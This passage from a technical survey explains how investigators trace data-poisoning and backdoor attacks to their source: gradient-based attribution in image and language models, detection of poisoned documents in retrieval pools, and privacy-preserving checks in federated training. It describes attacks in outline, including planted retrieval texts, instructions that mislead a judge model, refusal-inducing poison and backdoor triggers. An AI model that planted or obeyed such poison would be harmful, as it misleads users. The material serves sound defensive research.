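An investigator can also estimate how each sample changed the model during training. Training on a sample z moves the parameters by −η g(z), where g(z) is the sample's gradient and η is the step size. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on another example ẑ by −η g(z) · g(ẑ). The dot product, written ·, multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Let ẑ be the stickered stop sign paired with the model's wrong answer, "speed limit". If the dot product is positive, training on z made the wrong answer more likely. TracInCP (Pruthi et al., 2020) adds up these products over several checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

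*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) tested such scores on image classifiers trained on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Classifiers trained without the zeros did little better than guess when shown a zero, while those trained with them always answered "airplane", so the 150 zeros were plainly responsible. Yet across 30 trained networks, none of the four existing scores consistently placed zeros among the five most responsible samples.

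The scores failed because the classifiers had learned the zeros so well. Their loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude below their loss on the photographs. A small loss gives a small gradient, and a small gradient gives a small dot product whatever its direction. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore divided every gradient by its length, so that only direction counts. They call the resulting score GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity:

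GAS(z, ẑ) = Σ_{t∈T} η_t · [g_t(z) · g_t(ẑ)] / [‖g_t(z)‖ ‖g_t(ẑ)‖]

Here T is the set of checkpoints and η_t is the step size at checkpoint t. g_t(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training sample, and g_t(ẑ) is the gradient of the loss on the faulty input paired with the wrong answer, both computed with the parameters saved at checkpoint t. ‖ ‖ means length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The original formula also divides by the batch size, which doesn't affect the ranking if every batch is the same size.

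In a model with only two parameters, the fault's gradient at one checkpoint might be (4, 3), with length 5. A clean sample has the gradient (0, 10), with length 10, and a poisoned sample has (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. The dot products with the fault's gradient are 4×0 + 3×10 = 30 for the clean sample and 4×0.3 + 3×0.4 = 2.4 for the poisoned one, so TracInCP would trace the fault to the clean sample. The cosines are 30/(5×10) = 0.6 and 2.4/(5×0.5) = 0.96, so the poisoned sample ranks higher by cosine. If the step size is 0.1, this checkpoint adds 0.06 to the clean sample's score and 0.096 to the poisoned sample's. If a later checkpoint has a step size of 0.05 and cosines of −0.2 for the clean sample and 0.9 for the poisoned one, their final scores are 0.05 and 0.141.

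With this change, the zeros consistently filled the top five places. Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested GAS on four published attacks, along with a variant that normalises each layer separately. One attack hid 50 poisoned sentences among 67,349 film-review snippets used to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. The scores identified the poisoned samples almost perfectly in this attack and in one on speech recognition, and identified most of the poisoned samples in the two attacks on image classifiers.

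The scores also work without planted data, which matters for honest mistakes such as a mislabelled batch. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose ordinary test images that a classifier got wrong in 10% to 20% of retrainings. They deleted the training images with the highest scores for one of these test images, trained 20 new classifiers and counted how many misclassified it. The error rate was clearly higher than after random deletions, so the correct answer had depended on the deleted high-scoring images.

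To clean a poisoned model, Hammoudeh and Lowd delete the samples with exceptionally high scores, retrain, and repeat until the wrong answer disappears. They acknowledge that this is bound to succeed on the input in question, because deletion continues until it does. Success therefore doesn't show that all the deleted samples were bad. They suggest limiting how much is deleted and having a person investigate if more deletion seems necessary.

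### Altering the faulty input

Ordinary pictures of speed-limit signs also teach a model to answer "speed limit", so they may score highly for the stickered stop sign. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) try to filter out these pictures by scoring every training sample twice, before and after altering the misclassified input.

Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how the finished model's answer would change if one training sample counted for slightly more. Like TracInCP, they multiply two gradients, but they also correct for the curvature of the loss, the rate at which the gradients themselves change. Exact curvature is far too expensive to compute for a large network, so Li and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC. For training sample z_i and alteration a_j, the change in influence is

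ΔInfl(i, j) = Infl(z_i, a_j(ẑ)) − Infl(z_i, ẑ)

Each alteration replaces the wrong answer with a random label to expose the poison, and blurs, rotates or recolours the image to reduce false alarms. The stickered stop sign might become a blurred stop sign labelled "bicycle". Samples that taught the model to connect the sticker with "speed limit" should lose influence under every alteration, while the influence of clean samples goes up or down without a clear pattern. The software flags a sample if its influence falls by more than a set threshold under nearly all the alterations.

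Δ-Influence needs only one affected input to run. Li and colleagues tested it with three attacks on each of two image datasets, poisoning between 0.25% and 1% of the 50,000 training images. They compared it with activation clustering, spectral signatures, a filter that looks for backdoor patterns in an image's frequencies, EK-FAC by itself and the influence estimator from *TRAK* (2023). They retrained the model without the images each detector flagged, and counted a success if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six cases, and the next best detectors, activation clustering and EK-FAC, succeeded in three each.

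| Detector | Precision in the six cases | Recall in the six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Δ-Influence | 2.1–37.3% | 19.4–100% |
| EK-FAC alone | 0.4–3.2% | 17.4–100% |
| TRAK | 0.2–1.9% | 48.0–100% |
| Activation clustering | 0.3–2.2% | 55.2–100% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.3–3.6% | 35.2–96.8% |
| Frequency filter | 0.1–10.2% | 2.4–93.6% |

Even the best detector mostly flagged clean images. In one case it found all 125 poisoned images with a precision of 2.9%, so it flagged about 4,300 images, of which nearly 4,200 were clean. Removing them all barely changed the model's accuracy, but about 97% of accusations based on the list would be wrong.

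Precision also depends heavily on the set-up. Spectral signatures had a precision of 95.3% in tests by Shan and colleagues but 3.6% in later tests by Li and colleagues, on the same kind of patch attack and the same dataset. One difference is that Shan and colleagues poisoned ten times as many images. Li and colleagues did not include Poison Forensics in their comparison, so its 98% cannot be compared with their figures.

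A tracing method with low recall can still stop an attack. For Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images in one dataset, yet removing the flagged images stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 80.6% of the poisoned images left the attack fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that a few of the poisoned images cause nearly all of the attack's effect. But the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the poisoned ones.

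An investigator who already has a poisoned training image can start the trace from it, but this does not always work. When Li and colleagues tried it against the Witches' Brew attack, it worked on one dataset but failed on the other, where it found 8.4% of the poison and the attack remained fully effective. Starting from more examples of the fault itself helps, up to a point. In a patch attack on larger images, with 10% of the training set poisoned, precision rose from 49.0% with one affected input to 66.7% with five, but using ten added almost nothing.

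### Tracing what a language model wrote

A language model's fault is usually a passage of text, and the quickest way to investigate it is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that does this across trillions of tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. Each comparison halves the part of the index left to search, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons.

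According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool splits the model's output into tokens and, starting from each token that begins a word, finds the longest passage that also occurs verbatim in the corpus. It trims passages that would end mid-word and drops any that lie inside a longer match. In the survey's example, a short biography of Celine Dion, one match is "performing at a young age and gained". Those words could come from almost any singer's biography, so finding them in a document doesn't show that the model learned anything about Dion there.

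OLMoTrace can also miss the true source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts a verbatim match, so a long match breaks into short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did better than HST, a competing method, on snippets of 7 tokens, but its mean reciprocal rank was 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than HST's on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Mean reciprocal rank is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

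Text matching cannot find poisoned examples that share no words with the faulty output. If a model trained on Phantom Transfer data declares its love for the United Kingdom, searching for the words in that declaration will not find a poisoned example whose answer is "59°". Gradient scores avoid this limitation in principle, because they compare the examples' effects on the parameters instead of their wording.

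Gradient-based methods need much more computation, however. As Rose and colleagues point out, computing the gradients at a single checkpoint means running the whole training set forwards and backwards through the model. Training a large language model involves the same passes, made only once or a few times over most of the data, so scoring an entire pretraining corpus at one checkpoint would take an amount of computation comparable to training the model. The gradients also take up a lot of storage. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so gradients for a million documents would fill 14 petabytes. A common remedy is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers while preserving dot products on average. With 4,096 numbers per document, the million gradients would need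 only about 8 gigabytes. The developer can compute these lists once and reuse them for every later fault.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the model in two opposite directions on the sentence in question, then ranks the training samples by how much their loss differs between the two adjusted models. This avoids computing a separate gradient for every training sample, but still requires running both models on every candidate. Attribution software is also becoming easier to obtain. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents an open-source library for attribution at the scale of large language models, and Bergson, another open-source library, appeared the same year.

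An investigator could save money by using a word search to pick a few thousand candidates and scoring only those. But the search would miss any poison that shares no words with the output.

It is unclear whether the extra computation gives better results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons conflict. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. This may be partly because benchmarks differ in what they count as a correct answer. In the fact-tracing test used in *TRAK*, researchers fine-tune a language model on a set of abstracts and select the questions it can answer only after that training. For each question, an attribution method then has to find the abstracts that express the same fact. Word search is well suited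 to this task, but an abstract can express a fact without being the one the model learned it from, so a high score is weak evidence that a method finds the data that caused the model's answer.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses a more controlled benchmark that fixes the training procedure and changes one property of the corpus at a time. Redundant documents and distractors, both common in web corpora, each made attribution less accurate. The usual gradient methods average the loss over all the tokens in a document, so one false sentence in a long, otherwise accurate article has little effect on the article's score. Scoring each token separately and combining only the highest scores improved the results.

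Directly testing whether a document caused an output requires changing the training data and retraining the model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) did this for language models. It used influence estimates to identify the data behind particular internal components, then changed that data to check whether the components developed differently. The results support using influence estimates in language models, but an investigator usually starts from a bad answer, which may depend on many components. Because the benchmarks conflict, there is no dependable general figure for how often a top-ranked document caused an output rather than merely resembling it.

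To test whether the top-ranked fine-tuning samples contributed to a particular fault, an investigator can often retrain the model twice, once without those samples and once without the same number of randomly chosen ones. This is affordable because a fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples. If the fault disappears only in the first run, the top-ranked samples contributed to it. Repeating a large model's pretraining for this test would rarely be worth the cost. The investigator could instead run the comparison on a small model trained on part of the corpus, provided that the small model also shows the fault.

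## How is a wrong answer traced to documents in a retrieval pool?

When a model answers from a retrieval pool, it receives only the K documents that the retriever selected, often five, so an investigator has few to check for the cause of a wrong answer. The investigator can remove a suspect document, ask the question again and see within seconds whether the answer changes. This doesn't require computing gradients or retraining a model, so it works even for companies that rent both the retriever and the language model and can't inspect their parameters.

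The short list can still be misleading. An attacker may have planted more than K documents, and the rest will move up the ranking once someone deletes the ones above them. Or the listed documents may not have caused the error, because the model learned it in training.

### Judging documents one at a time

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present RAGForensics, which they describe as the first tracing system for retrieval pools. It starts from a user's report, which contains the question and the wrong answer. The software then runs a loop:

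1. It retrieves the K documents that best match the question, using the system's own retriever.
2. A language model judges each document separately.
3. The software removes every document that the judge flags.
4. It retrieves K documents again from what remains, and stops when all K pass.

The judge reads the question, one document and the reported answer. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to ignore outside knowledge and decide whether the document tries to induce that answer, whether or not the answer is correct. They chose this wording partly because a model with safety training might otherwise react to false or harmful text instead of judging it. The judge therefore doesn't need the correct answer, but it can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. If a user reports a correct answer as wrong, the judge will flag the documents that support that answer.

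Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer that the time limit for returns is 90 days, when it is really 30. The customer complains, and the shop runs the loop with K = 5:

| Round | Documents retrieved | Flagged and removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted text A, planted text B, returns policy, planted text C, delivery page | A, B, C |
| 2 | Returns policy, delivery page, planted text D, gift-card page, warranty page | D |
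| 3 | Returns policy, delivery page, gift-card page, warranty page, opening hours | None |

Text D originally ranked sixth, so the assistant had not read it when it gave the wrong answer. If the shop had stopped after the first round, D would have entered the top five and might have caused the same error again. The whole trace requires judging only nine different documents, however many the shop has stored.

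The researchers tested RAGForensics on three question sets: Natural Questions, MS-MARCO (Bing searches), and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents). They used two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants an instruction to give the wrong answer. They collected 50 successful incidents of each attack on each question set, 450 in all. Each question had five poisoned texts, K was 5, and GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and judged the documents.

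The judge classified at least 97.4% of the documents correctly in every combination. It flagged at most 2.7% of the sound documents and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. At a false positive rate of 2.7%, the loop would remove a sound document in about one incident in seven, because it examines at least five sound documents per incident.

Simpler methods were much less reliable. When asked which documents it had used, the answering model omitted 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts. Searching the documents for keywords from the wrong answer flagged 9% to 49% of the sound documents. An adaptation of Poison Forensics, in which a language model sorted the retrieved documents into two groups and tested each group, missed 30% to 63% of the PoisonedRAG texts.

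An attacker who knows about the judge can try to deceive it. In one test, every poisoned text ended with a claim that it would produce the correct answer. In another, the poisoned text contained the correct answer. The judge still classified at least 96.4% of documents correctly, although it now flagged up to 4.3% of the sound ones and missed up to 4.7% of the poisoned ones.

Removing the flagged documents eliminated the attacker's answer on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and left it in 6% to 12% of the HotpotQA incidents. But the system then gave the correct answer only 40% to 84% of the time. It had been instructed to say it didn't know if the documents didn't contain the answer, which presumably explains some of the other responses. Zhang and colleagues raised the figure to 96% to 100% by also adding a correct text for each question, wrapped in a tag that the model had been told to trust.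 But someone has to supply the correct answer, and an attacker who learns the tag could put it on a poisoned text.

RAGForensics does not work against untargeted attacks, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. If one planted text gives a bridge's opening year as 1912 and another gives 1925, a user's report of the answer "1912" leads only to the first. The second can still cause an error, which the operator can't trace until someone reports it.

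### When the attacker wants a refusal

Some attackers plant texts that make the assistant refuse to answer, so a customer who asks about returns reads something like "I can not provide false or misleading information". In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested RAGForensics on four attacks used this way. RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Across five question sets, the assistant still refused in 55% to 97% of cases after the flagged texts were removed. The result is credible because several of the researchers had built RAGForensics themselves. They blame instructions in the poisoned texts for misleading the judge.

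Their replacement, RAGOrigin, uses scores instead of a verdict. It first decides how many documents to examine. To do this, it ranks the stored documents by similarity to the question, divides the ranking into groups of K, and asks the question again with each group in turn as the only source. It stops when half of the groups tried so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. In the shop example, the first five documents would reproduce "90 days". If the next five, which include text D, also reproduced it, RAGOrigin would need two more groups that didn't, so it would examine 20 documents.

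Each document u in this range receives three measurements:

- ES(u), the similarity between the embeddings of the document and the question
- SC(u), the average log probability that a language model assigns to the words of the question after reading the document
- GC(u), the average log probability that it assigns to the words of the wrong answer after reading the document and the question

A log probability is closer to zero the more likely the words are. Because the measurements have different scales, the software standardises each one by subtracting its average over the examined documents and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. The responsibility score is the mean of the three standardised values:

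RS(u) = [ES′(u) + SC′(u) + GC′(u)] / 3

The shop's genuine returns policy might have values of 0.9, 1.0 and −1.2. It fits the question well but makes "90 days" unlikely, so its score is 0.23. Planted text A might have values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, for a score of 0.93. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the documents into two groups by score, and the software flags the higher-scoring group. Nobody has to choose a threshold or guess how many texts the attacker planted.

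In tests with nine attacks, including the refusal attacks, on five question sets, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of the sound documents and missed at most about 1% of the poisoned ones. A trace took around two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics cards and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees. The small model that computes the probabilities doesn't have to be the one that gave the wrong answer. A model with 500 million parameters worked almost as well as one with 8 billion.

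The researchers also tried an attack in which two documents cause an error that neither causes alone. One document might say that Tim Cook runs Apple in 2024 and Sam Altman will run it in 2026, while the other instructs the model to answer only for 2026. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of such documents and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the clean ones. Each attack document began with a copy of the target question, which probably helped, since two of the three measurements give higher scores to documents that closely match the question. Deleting either document would also have stopped the error, but the other would have stayed in the pool, where it could cause another error if combined with a new document.

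The clustering step always produces two groups. If none of 20 documents caused the error, it will still flag the ones with higher scores. An operator therefore needs to establish that the documents caused the error before blaming any of them.

### Errors that nobody planted

After RAGForensics traces a wrong answer to documents in the pool, it tests whether poison was the cause. It removes the flagged documents and reruns the question, and if the same wrong answer comes back, it rules out poison. The operator should then put the documents back, since the result is a reason to think they were harmless. Zhang and colleagues describe this test but don't measure how often it is right.

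The test proposed with RAGOrigin is run first and doesn't require deleting documents. The software gives the model the question without any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the software attributes the error to the model. Zhang and colleagues report that this identified 97% of errors in a collection of 100 errors from each question set.

All of those errors came from unpoisoned stores, so they don't cover an attacker who plants documents promoting a common misconception that the model already repeats. The model would give the same wrong answer without the documents, so the test would not identify them as the cause. Deleting the poison would not change the answer either, so both tests can attribute the error to the model, even though the poison would prevent a correct document from changing the model's answer.

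If the shop forgot to delete its old returns policy, which allowed 90 days, the judge in RAGForensics should flag that outdated document just as it flags a planted text. Removing it would be right even though nobody attacked the shop.

### Removing a sentence, a passage or a document

Document stores usually divide long documents into passages, often called chunks, which the retriever returns. An operator who finds a bad passage has to decide how much to remove. Suppose a vandal inserts "Customers have 90 days to return any purchase" into a shop's returns policy. Deleting the whole policy would leave customers without the correct rules on refunds and damaged goods. Deleting only the passage would keep the rest of the policy but lose the accurate sentences around the false one.

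*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system designed to find the false words themselves. It records each question with the retrieved passages, the exact text given to the model, and the answer. When someone flags an answer, the system hides parts of the recorded text and checks how the answer changes.

The system first searches for the wrong answer's own words. If the wrong answer is "90 days", it finds the highest-ranked passage containing that phrase, hides the phrase and runs the question again. If the error persists, it hides up to five passages, one at a time, and selects the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most. It does the same with up to five sentences from that passage, then with up to 12 shorter phrases. Finally, it halves the best candidate up to six times, each time keeping a half that still suppresses the error when hidden. If the wrong answer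 remains or a different wrong answer replaces it, the search can run twice more, so it can find several planted phrases.

Editing a passage changes its embedding and may push it out of the top K. The error would then disappear because the model no longer read the passage, even if the edit had missed the false words. Working from the record avoids this problem. RAGCharacter keeps the retrieved passages fixed while it hides parts of them.

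Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter with five attacks and six language models, measuring the share of flagged characters that lay outside the planted span. On Natural Questions, this share was 0.3% to 13% for RAGCharacter and 92% to 98% for methods that flag whole passages. On MS-MARCO, which was harder, it was up to 23% for RAGCharacter and 76% to 97% for the whole-passage methods.

Part of the contrast arises because a method that flags whole passages will also flag text that did not cause the wrong answer. A fairer comparison is with a version of RAGForensics that had to quote the words responsible. On Natural Questions with the four open models, 29% to 71% of the characters this version flagged were wrongly flagged, compared with at most 13% for RAGCharacter. The tests also favored RAGCharacter's shortcut, because they used incidents in which the answer matched a planted claim.

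The shortcut is much less useful when a model refuses to answer, because the investigator has no false words to look for. This may matter more as models become more cautious. On Natural Questions, Google's Gemma repeated planted claims in 86% to 95% of cases, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeated them in 3% to 6% and declined to answer in 93% to 97%. Declining protects users from the false claim, but they don't get the correct answer either.

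Removing documents in groups can do more damage than removing passages one at a time. GuardRAG (2026) describes a case in which a cluster of five poisoned and four sound documents was removed together. Repeating the reported question may not reveal the loss, because the four sound documents may be the only ones that answer some other question. Before making the deletion permanent, an operator could repeat recent questions that had used those documents and compare the answers.

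Removing only the smallest possible phrase is not always the best remedy either. It suits the vandalised returns policy, where an editor can restore the original sentence. But if an operator removes just the words "90 days" from a PoisonedRAG text, the rest still matches the question and takes up one of the five places for documents given to the model, so the whole text should be deleted. Cui and Liu treat the span they find as evidence and let the operator decide what to delete, which is sensible because the choice depends on whether the surrounding text has any value.

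### Stopping a bad answer before it reaches the user

A trace cannot begin until somebody notices an error, and a customer who reads "90 days" may have no reason to doubt it. Some systems therefore check the retrieved documents before the model answers each question.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, propose TRACE, which looks for the same influential words in several documents. For each token in a document, it computes

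Influence(x_i) = ‖∇_{x_i} log P(y | x)‖

where x is the document, x_i is the embedding of its i-th token, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The value is large if a small change to the token would greatly alter the probability of that phrase. TRACE picks the five most influential tokens in each document, joins neighbouring ones into phrases, and keeps phrases that recur in at least three or four of the five documents, depending on the setting. It then repeats the calculation with each remaining phrase in place of y, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens again recur across documents. The calculation needs gradients, so it requires a model whose parameters are available.

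In a balanced setting, TRACE detected over 80% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions. In a more sensitive setting, it detected 95% to 100% of attacks across three models, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics with the same models as judges, but this comparison did not cover false alarms. TRACE took 1 to 9 seconds per question, and RAGForensics took 5 to 17. TRACE also revealed a word from the attacker's chosen answer in more than 70% of cases, without anyone reporting an error.

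These tests used five poisoned documents per question. A single bad document cannot make a phrase recur in three documents, so it should go undetected unless other documents contain the same phrase. The journalist who declared himself a champion hot-dog eater needed only one article. RAGForensics does not depend on repeated phrases, because it evaluates each document separately.

Agreement among sound documents causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 clean sets in which at least three documents supported the correct answer, and ran them through three models. TRACE raised false alarms in 39% of these runs. The sample is small, but the difficulty is easy to see. If five reliable pages say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the word "Canberra" will be influential in all of them. An operator who deleted documents after every alarm would remove some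 of the best-supported facts from the pool.

Other defences let the model answer but try to reduce the influence of bad documents. RobustRAG, from 2024, has the model answer from each document separately, discards keywords that appear in few of the answers, and composes a final answer from the remaining keywords. It fails if more than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned. In the RAGForensics tests, the attacker had planted five texts per question and the retriever returned five. The model still gave the attacker's answer in 14% to 82% of incidents with RobustRAG, compared with 0% to 12% after RAGForensics had removed the texts it traced. Zhang and colleagues also tried retrieving 50 documents instead of five to dilute the poisoned texts, but the model still gave the attacker's answer in 52% to 84% of incidents.

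Tracing has an advantage in this comparison because a user has already identified the wrong answer. RobustRAG works without that information, but it can protect the first person who asks. TRIS and Cordon-MAS also filter at answer time. Such filtering protects one answer but leaves the poisoned document in the pool, where it can be retrieved again for the next user or by another system that has no filter.

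The two approaches work well together because an alarm at answer time can start a trace without a user's complaint. The operator can then remove the traced document for everyone, provided they also remove copies from other indexes and caches. However, each trace covers only one question. If an attacker has planted five texts for each of 100 questions, the first trace will find about five of the 500. To find the rest without waiting for 99 more complaints, the operator has to examine everything else that the contributor of those five submitted.

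## How can contributions be checked when nobody may see them?

Screening data and tracing faults normally require a person or program to read the data. Suppose six hospitals want to jointly train a model that recognises skin cancer in photographs, but none may share its patients' records. Before the others use a hospital's contribution, that hospital can prove that the data meets agreed conditions without revealing it. If the finished model later makes a suspicious mistake, the hospitals can trace its source using secure multi-party computation (MPC), which reveals only the result.

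### Limits on a hidden update

In federated learning, hospitals can use secure aggregation to hide their parameter changes from the server, which can read only their sum. *Armadillo* (2025) describes a common version in which each pair of participants agrees on secret random numbers that one adds and the other subtracts. If hospital A wants to send 40, hospital B wants to send 25 and their secret number is 613, then A sends 653 and B sends −588. The server can't work out either hospital's original number from its message, but the two messages add up to 65.

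The masks also rule out defences such as the median, because the server can no longer compare one hospital's update with another's. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) restores a limited check by requiring each participant to supply a zero-knowledge proof that its masked update stays within a bound. The bound can apply to the largest entry or to the length of the whole update. If the length limit were 1, an update of (0.3, −0.4) would pass because its length is 0.5, but a hospital that multiplied that update by 100 to overwrite everyone else's would fail. The proof has to cover every entry, since one very large change can corrupt a model. A laptop needs under 80 seconds to prove such a bound for 250,000 entries.

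In ACORN-detect, the simpler version, a failed proof stops the round, so one hospital could block training indefinitely by sending bad proofs. ACORN-robust identifies the cheating hospital and leaves its update out of the sum. However, the security proof for ACORN-robust assumes that the server follows the protocol.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a much wider choice of checks. The server can apply any public test that can be written as additions and multiplications, and the other participants do the checking. They use Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number as the starting height of a line or curve. To share the number 40, a hospital might pick a random slope of 7 and send the other five hospitals the heights of the line 40 + 7x at x = 1 to 5, which are 47, 54, 61, 68 and 75. A single height fits lines with any starting point, so no hospital can recover the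 40 alone, but any two heights determine the line. If one hospital falsely reports 90 instead of 61, the other four heights still lie on one line, which shows that the 90 is false. The hospitals can also add up their shares of all the updates that passed and reveal only the total.

This correction works only if fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious, so a group of six can tolerate one. It also requires a lot of communication. According to Bell and colleagues, with 100 participants and an update of 10,000 numbers, each participant's traffic is 94 megabytes in EIFFeL, 365 kilobytes in ACORN-robust and 47 kilobytes in ACORN-detect. But EIFFeL's traffic grows with the square of the number of participants. If that holds for small groups, six hospitals would need only about 0.3 megabytes each for the same update. ACORN suits thousands of phones, but a few hospitals can probably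 handle EIFFeL's traffic to get its wider choice of checks.

Neither system removes poison that looks like an ordinary update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define a correct result as the sum of all the honest updates plus the well-formed updates of some malicious participants. A hospital that trains on photographs with a yellow sticker in the corner, all labelled "harmless", can therefore plant a backdoor without breaking any limit on update size. Bell and colleagues review experiments in which such limits worked well against attacks that reduce a model's general accuracy, but sustained attacks on rare inputs still succeeded. Photographs of a rare skin cancer would be such inputs. The encouraging results also come largely from systems with very many devices, whereas each of six hospitals supplies a sixth of the average.

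Some newer schemes test each hidden update on other participants' private data inside MPC. This could expose an update that makes the model worse at diagnosing ordinary patients, but it would probably miss the sticker because the other hospitals' photographs don't contain it.

EIFFeL also assumes that honest updates pass the test. The test is public, so a hospital can check its update privately first, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reason that a hospital whose update fails has no incentive to take part. If the only children's hospital in the group produces unusually large updates that fail the test, it would have to shrink them or stay out.

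### Tests on the hidden records

Hospitals that train inside MPC load their records in hidden form, so they can test the records instead of the updates. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) combines MPC with zero-knowledge proofs to do this. Each hospital first loads its records, which fixes them. The hospitals announce the tests only afterwards, so nobody can adjust the records to pass. Each hospital proves its results to every other hospital, and a further check confirms that the records in the proofs are the ones that will train the model.

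The tests can check the range of every entry, the mean and variance of a column, or a histogram. They can also check combinations of attributes, such as whether the mix of age, sex and income matches the population. Four attributes with 25 possible values each give 390,625 combinations, and the obvious way to hide which one a record has is to update a counter for every combination each time a record is processed. HOLMES instead compresses the histogram with a random projection, which Chang and colleagues estimate is about 10,000 times faster in this case. A full set of tests took 29 seconds on marketing records from two banks, each with 41,188 customers and 21 attributes.

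To see how much tampering the tests would miss, the researchers generated 40,000 numbers with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 10, and split them into an honest half and a corrupted half. They then changed entries in the corrupted half by one unit at a time. The corrupted half failed a test if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. It failed the histogram tests when about 5% of the entries had changed, the tests of the mean at about 10%, and the test of the variance at about 13%.

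A change of one unit is tiny, and larger changes in one direction would shift the mean sooner. But an attacker can choose changes that cancel out. If a hospital swaps the diagnoses of 300 cancer patients and 300 healthy ones, the histogram of every column stays the same. A test that combines diagnosis with other columns might reveal the swap, but only if those columns help predict the diagnosis and the swap affects enough records. Many of the backdoors in earlier sections needed less than 1% of the training data, well below the smallest share at which these tests detected a change.

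Sound data can also fail these tests. Chang and colleagues compared halves of the same dataset, which should differ only by chance, but data from real hospitals also differ because the hospitals treat different patients. The children's hospital would fail any test that compared its patients' ages with the census. At the 5% level, 20 independent tests on perfectly matched data would still produce one failure on average. In HOLMES, the participants decide which tests make sense. A failed comparison is better treated as a reason to ask the hospital about its patients than as evidence of poisoning.

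### One score per hospital

Suppose the finished model calls a melanoma harmless, and a doctor notices a yellow sticker in the photograph. Rose and colleagues' system, UTrace, can trace the mistake to a hospital without revealing any training photograph. It compares gradients as the GAS score does, but inside MPC, and combines the results into one score per contributor.

Most of the work happens during training. The hospitals split their records into shares and send them to the MPC servers, which train the model. At regular checkpoints, the servers also compute each photograph's gradient for the last layer or two of the network. This takes little more computation than running the photograph through the model once, because the calculation doesn't go back through the earlier layers. The servers then shorten each gradient by random projection. They draw a new random matrix for each checkpoint,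 so that one unlucky matrix can't distort the whole comparison.

In the tests on CIFAR-10, the servers kept 64 numbers for each picture at each of 50 checkpoints, or 3,200 numbers per picture. They stored these as shares too, so no single server could read them. Because the gradients are saved, the hospitals don't have to supply their records again for a trace. By then, some may have left the group or been required by law to delete the records.

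When the doctor reports the mistake, the system carries out these steps on hidden data:

1. It computes the gradient of the stickered photograph, paired with the wrong answer "harmless", at each saved checkpoint.
2. It shortens these gradients with the matrices saved during training.
3. It computes a GAS score for every training photograph from the cosines of the shortened gradients.
4. It sorts each hospital's photographs by score and averages the k highest.
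5. It reveals the hospitals' ranking, or only the names of those above a threshold.

The average covers only the top k scores because a malicious hospital can hide a little poison among a lot of clean data. Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 photographs, of which 10 poisoned ones score 0.9 and the rest score 0.02. The overall mean is (10 × 0.9 + 990 × 0.02)/1,000, or about 0.029. An honest hospital whose photographs all score 0.03 would score higher. With k = 10, the malicious hospital's score is 0.9 and the honest hospital's is still 0.03.

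If k is too small, one odd photograph can make an honest hospital look malicious, but if k is too large, sound photographs dilute the poisoned ones. In this example, k = 100 lowers the malicious hospital's score to 0.108. Rose and colleagues used k = 32 for CIFAR-10. In one test with four malicious contributors, raising k from 32 to 64 cut the share of malicious contributors they caught from nearly all to under 40%. Dilution can't explain that drop, because each of the four held about 625 poisoned pictures, far more than 64. Another attack was easiest to trace with k = 256, so the investigator has to choose k without knowing which value suits the attack.

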